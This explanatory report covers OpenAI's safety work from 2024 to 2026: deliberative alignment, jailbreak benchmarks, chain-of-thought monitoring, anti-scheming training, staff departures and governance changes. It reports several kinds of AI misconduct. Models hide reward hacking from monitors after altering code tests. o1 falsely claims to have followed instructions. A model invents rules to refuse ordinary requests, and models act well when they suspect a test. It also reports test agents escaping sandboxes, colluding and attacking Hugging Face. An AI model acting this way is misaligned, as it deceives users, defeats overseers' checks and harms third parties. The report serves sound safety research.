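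3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that it learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer without having the rules in front of it.
4. It then applies reinforcement learning, using the second model as a grader that can consult the rules.

Older methods train a model on examples of good and bad answers, and the model has to infer the rules from them. This takes many examples, and the model may get the rules wrong. Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, uses written principles only to produce the labels, so the model in training never learns the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* praised the OpenAI team's work and described OpenAI's new method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought.

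In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask how to take untraceable payments for a porn site so that the police can't find him. He tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the code as a trick, and checks the request against the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses.

The method produced large gains on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The score OpenAI used counts only the most effective 10% of techniques for each harmful request. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A model could also score well by refusing everything, so OpenAI tested harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process. On XSTest, a public set of these, o1-preview answered 97.6% and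 GPT-4o 92.4%. On OpenAI's own set, o1-preview answered 93% and GPT-4o 91%.

The finished o1 fell back to 94% on XSTest, still ahead of GPT-4o. When requests combined text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but it also gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful ones, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's claim that o1 became both safer and more permissive therefore fits the text results better than the image results.

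StrongREJECT also consists of known attacks designed for models that don't reason before answering. o1 had no such lead in Gray Swan's public contest, where attackers could adapt to the model.

### Can OpenAI train the reasoning and still trust it?

OpenAI's two posts seem to contradict each other. In September the company wrote that it couldn't train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, but in December it described fine-tuning a model on reasoning about policy. It had also reported, a few paragraphs earlier in the September post, that building policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach them to the model.

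The research paper behind the December post describes two stages of training in its introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation. The first stage, fine-tuning, uses process-based supervision, which trains the reasoning itself. The second, reinforcement learning, uses outcome-based supervision, which scores results. According to Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover, who studied deception in the o-series models, the grader in the second stage never sees the chain of thought.

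The separation answers the more serious half of the objection. A grader that read the reasoning during reinforcement learning would reward a model for hiding bad intentions as well as for having none. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed this happening at OpenAI in a March 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They gave a model programming tasks that it could cheat on by altering the tests of its code, and had GPT-4o check its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they also rewarded the model for not setting off this monitor, it cheated less and solved more problems honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating because the model no longer mentioned its plans.

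The fine-tuning stage is harder to defend because it does train policy compliance onto the chain of thought, and a model that knows the policy selects the examples. Baker and colleagues, one of whom was lead author on the deliberative alignment paper, concede that this stage could make reasoning less monitorable and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen the effect. They had not measured this. Copying a fixed set of examples probably puts less pressure on a model to conceal things than a reward for fooling a grader would, but OpenAI's September statement ruled out both.

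OpenAI would also find it hard to give up the fine-tuning. Halstead and Westover report that o1-preview skipped the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. If so, its jump on StrongREJECT came without that stage.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader also has a drawback, since the grader can't tell when a model lies about how it reached an answer. Halstead and Westover asked o1 and o1-preview to run a long calculation by hand, step by step, and then to admit any steps they had skipped. Across five versions of the prompt, o1 falsely claimed to have followed the instructions in 123 of 150 trials, and o1-preview in 61 of about 150, according to their table. (The percentages in their text don't match the table and are much lower, but o1's is still the higher of the two.) The result fits their theory that the second stage rewards this kind of lie, but doesn't prove it, because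 the two models may have differed in other training too.

### An early monitor

In December 2024, OpenAI reported an early attempt to monitor the reasoning of its o1 models. It had prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 responses and the reasoning behind them, and GPT-4o flagged 180, or 0.17%.

In about half of these (91), the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. When one user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, the model reasoned that using AI for this would be academic "doping" and refused. This looks like a natural hazard of deliberative alignment, since the model has to recall its rules from memory and can get them wrong. In another 43 cases, the model made something up and its reasoning suggested that it knew it was doing so, usually when a user wanted references that it couldn't look up. The other 46 were mostly harmless.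 OpenAI found no case of the model deceiving a user for any purpose other than to satisfy the request.

The 0.17% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often o1 deceived people. The prompts were synthetic, and OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the responses came from o1 or o1-preview. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of test cases. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have flagged about 8,000, far more than it did, so most of its mistakes on ordinary conversations must have been of another kind, possibly missed deceptions. It also couldn't detect deception that left no trace in the reasoning or the answer.

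Later monitors did better on a harder task. While OpenAI was training a successor to o1, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to watch for two tricks the model had found for skipping the tests of its code. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only actions and answers.

### Does the method work beyond refusals?

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz thought the method worked well against jailbreaks but would be frightening as a company's main alignment strategy. He argued that it helps a model with good goals avoid mistakes within written rules, but if the model has bad goals or the rules are wrong, careful reasoning about the rules only helps it do the wrong thing. Early errors could also become entrenched because a model generates and judges the training data.

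OpenAI and Apollo Research later tried the method on a problem closer to his worry. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short set of principles against scheming, such as taking no covert actions and reporting any violations (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the fine-tuning again included the reasoning, while the reinforcement learning scored only actions.

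The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. They measured the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These results are much better evidence of generalisation than a jailbreak score, because different researchers built the test environments independently.

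Two findings make the thirty-fold improvement less impressive. On conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the training only reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. The trained models had also become more aware that someone might be testing them. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this awareness from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added it, so some of the improvement probably came from models behaving well because they suspected a test. Apollo Research argues that any training against scheming should work whether or not a model thinks it is being tested, and even on a model that already has bad goals.

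*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour that survives deliberative alignment back to the base model that developers started from. OpenAI now writes that the method helps models apply rules in new situations but is "not a complete solution".

### Does the reasoning stay readable?

OpenAI's tests depend on models continuing to reason in words that people can follow. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the opportunity to monitor this reasoning "new and fragile". Developers could lose it without training a model to hide anything, for example by adopting designs in which models reason in internal numbers instead of text.

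The measurements so far are fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports on 13 evaluations of whether a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and more so when they thought for longer. OpenAI saw no meaningful decline in monitorability across two large reinforcement learning runs, though these can't show what would happen in much larger ones. Monitoring worked less well on some tests, including one of whether models reveal in their reasoning that they are telling users what they want to hear.

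OpenAI's commitment has become less absolute since 2024. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on the chain of thought, which permits the fine-tuning used in deliberative alignment. They also promise that OpenAI will report monitorability results in the system cards of future leading reasoning models as long as its safety strategy relies on those results.

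The next month OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its rule against grading the reasoning. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a new automated check found that some training runs for released models had exposed the chain of thought to graders. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

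Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft and got OpenAI to add missing information, mostly agreed. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, its reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him. He was still concerned about rare but important thoughts. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only about 15 attempts in a million would be affected (the review's own figure is ten times too high). OpenAI's overall monitorability score might not change, but training runs are now so large that those attempts could still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such a desire.

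The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such thoughts. He considered it very plausible that two routine practices matter more. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on any tendency to leave things out. When a grader rewards only a model's answers, the polish it encourages can also spread to the reasoning.

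## Who left OpenAI's safety teams, and who was to control the company?

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left during 2024. In the last days of the year, the company proposed that its founding nonprofit give up control of the business.

Both questions go back to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-leader of its Superalignment team, which the company had formed that July to work out how to control AI smarter than people.

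### The departures

Several people in this table referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

| Person | Left in 2024 | Role | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance researcher | Had lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Made no complaint about safety |
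| Jan Leike | May | Co-leader of Superalignment | Products had taken priority over safety |
| John Schulman | August | Cofounder and alignment researcher | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research, at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | October | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish |

Leike announced his resignation on 15 May and explained it two days later, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's core priorities, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a much warmer farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’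 over AI safety*.

Kokotajlo and Leike left over safety concerns. Sutskever did not give that reason, and neither did Schulman, who denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he did not present his departure as a protest.

Friendly farewells from that spring are weak evidence, because departing employees had a financial reason not to criticise OpenAI. Those who refused to sign its exit agreement would lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could lose it if they later criticised the company. The agreement also forbade any mention of this clause. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms in May, Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company released former employees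 from the clause later that month. Schulman's praise came after that, so it deserves more weight than a farewell written under the old terms.

By August, at least seven other researchers had left, including Jeffrey Wu and Collin Burns (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. He was a critic of OpenAI by then, and his figure depends on whom he counted, but the named departures alone were a serious loss for a small field.

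### The promised 20%

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

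One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's actual share at about 1–2%. That figure could fit only the last reading, but OpenAI dissolved the team before its first year was over.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five thought it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but another said it had been there from the start. Their anonymous accounts match what Leike wrote under his own name, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI almost certainly broke the promise as most readers would have understood it.

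### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that they would move to other research groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and argued for close testing of the models OpenAI was building, putting less weight on theories about controlling future ones.

One reasonable argument for the reorganisation is that a separate safety team can write papers that the people training the models never use. Holmes cautiously defended the change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI kept producing safety research, including deliberative alignment that December. But that method makes current models follow rules, while the Superalignment team was supposed to prepare for models whose work people can no longer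 check.

On 28 May the board also created a Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left it in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release. The committee later became the main safeguard in the company's new structure.

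### Protecting the weights

One of the year's disputes was about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up most of a trained model and are stored in files. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it and without the company's safeguards.

In OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published on 3 May, the company explained why ordinary methods aren't enough. The owner of a cryptocurrency can keep the keys on a device that never touches the internet. A model is only useful if customers can reach it, and researchers need access to the weights to develop new ones. OpenAI proposed six measures:

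- Chips that keep the weights encrypted until they load them, so that only authorised chips can read them.
- Networks that let AI systems work cut off from the internet, and that keep a cloud provider's other customers and its own engineers away from the weights.
- Stricter physical security at data centres, including rules that require two people for sensitive tasks, and perhaps remote "kill switches" that isolate a site or wipe its data.
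- Security audits and standards written for AI.
- The use of AI to detect attacks.
- Overlapping defences, with research into how each of them might fail.

The post was mostly a research agenda. OpenAI admitted that the encryption technology for AI chips was immature and that similar technology on ordinary processors had had flaws. A month later, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined the protections OpenAI already used.

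OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI's formal reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, with the sensitive parts removed, to get their comments.

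OpenAI replied that it hadn't fired him over his security concerns, and it disputed his description of its security. Outsiders can't settle why he lost his job without the memo or the personnel file. The two sides largely agreed on the general danger. OpenAI's May post described skilled attackers with strategic aims and called for protection beyond existing controls. They disagreed about how bad OpenAI's security already was, which can't be determined from the post's list of future measures.

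In the post, OpenAI also assumed that the threat would come from people trying to get in. In 2026, its own models escaped their isolated test environments. The incident later tested the company's new structure.

### Reading GPT-4's internal activity

On 6 June 2024, about three weeks after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI published some of the team's work in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). Sutskever and Leike, two of the paper's nine authors, had both left OpenAI within the past month, as Willison pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. Wu, a third author, was gone by August.

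The researchers wanted to know what GPT-4 represents internally as it reads. At each word or piece of a word, the model holds a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for one idea and may respond to many unrelated ones. Nearly all the numbers are also active all the time. But a person thinking about a football match uses only a few of the concepts they know, so the researchers looked for a way to rewrite the list as a few active concepts.

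Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define it with two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is GPT-4's list of activations. The encoder, W_enc, turns it into scores for 16 million possible features, after subtracting an offset, b_pre. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The values of k in the paper's experiments included 32 and 128. The decoder, W_dec, uses the remaining features to build x̂, an approximation of the original list. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂.

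Earlier sparse autoencoders penalized large scores instead of fixing the number of active features. The penalty also shrank the scores of features that should have been active, a problem TopK avoids. Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their tests. In the largest autoencoder only 7% did, which was still more than a million features.

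Some of the features are easy to interpret. One activates on statements that something is flawed, such as software with "warts" or churches corrupted by people. Many others have no clear pattern, and even a plausible label can be wrong. In earlier work, one feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well because it covered all those cases, but it also covered many sentences in which the feature did not activate.

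The rewriting also lost a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with the approximation, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. By an older measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance, but the baseline for that measure is a model with all the activations set to zero, which performs so badly that even a poor approximation looks good. OpenAI used the tenfold loss in its post, which is the less misleading figure. The company thought a full map might need billions or trillions of features. Finding features at one point in the model also doesn't explain how the model computes or uses them.

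Later work made a complete map look less likely but found narrower uses for sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler tools were better at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. That June, OpenAI used one to find a feature in GPT-4o that was linked to a "misaligned persona" and became more active after training on bad advice. By November 2025, Gao and other OpenAI researchers were also training small models with few internal connections, so that people could follow how they worked from the start. Going into 2026, sparse autoencoders were useful for diagnosis but still far from providing the strong assurances about a model's behaviour that OpenAI had hoped interpretability would one day give.

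### The plan to change control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced the plan that mattered most for who would make the final decisions on safety, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*.

OpenAI began with donations, including $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than it could raise through donations. It therefore created a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would receive whatever was left after everyone reached their caps.

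Under the new plan, the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit would get shares at a price set by independent advisers and use them to fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The corporation would "run and control" the business.

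OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had estimated in 2019, that large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that investors willing to provide such sums wanted conventional equity. This is a decent argument for removing the caps but a much weaker one for removing the nonprofit's control, since a company can sell ordinary shares while one owner keeps the right to choose the board. OpenAI also argued that the existing structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

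Critics saw that as the point of the structure. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign against the plan, quotes Altman explaining in 2017 why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". A charity with billions of dollars in shares could pay for a lot of medical research, but it couldn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. Shares also give the charity a reason to want the company to make more money.

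### The reversal and its conditions

On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, with the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

Critics weren't satisfied. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the mission would still play a much weaker role than before. In another letter to the attorneys general, described by Lawfare, critics objected that key decision-makers would no longer have a legal duty to put the charitable mission first. The nonprofit could choose the directors, but they would work under the looser rules of a public benefit corporation. The board of such a company decides for itself how to weigh different interests, as The Fletcher School explains.

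The final agreement addressed part of this objection. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation can receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks.

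The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked how far OpenAI had kept them. Critics of the company wrote it, but they gave OpenAI credit in several places.

| Condition | Critics' finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Met |
| Directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security | In the company's charter, but doubtful in practice |
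| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Met |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Doubtful, with no known staff for overseeing the company |
| A second director, besides Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board | Nobody named yet, with a deadline in late October |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission | First report not yet published |

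The second condition is the most important because it keeps shareholders' profits out of safety decisions. Its effect depends on the wording of the mission and on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", which the company hasn't explained. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings over the years and quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor, who worried that the current mission doesn't explicitly mention safety. Directors who must consider only the mission therefore have to infer that it includes safety.

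The outcome also weakens OpenAI's original case, because the company evidently did not need to give up nonprofit control to raise a very large sum. Two months after the change, the Japanese company SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment with the nonprofit still in control. Investors may have accepted that control because they expected the nonprofit to use it rarely.

### Control in practice

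Some evidence suggests that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said there had been no pushback. He didn't publicly say which risks had worried the committee, so it's hard to tell whether these were difficult decisions.

On 21 July that year, OpenAI disclosed that models in its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been separated from each other had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't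 running on these tests.

Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that the company may not be putting the mission first. The inference is uncertain, because engineers can miss a warning under any corporate structure, and nobody has shown that a director chose profit over safety. It is also unclear what the committee knew beforehand. But the case makes the absence of staff look more serious. The committee's members all work part-time, and every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so the directors mostly oversee themselves.

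Musk had tried to undo the change in court. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury didn't decide whether he was right about the commitment. Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

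The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public, which OpenAI reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, not from its 26% stake. In July, a commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the sale until OpenAI discloses what this control could mean for investors. Not For Private Gain instead calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers, and the safety committee's right to block a release, will survive the sale.
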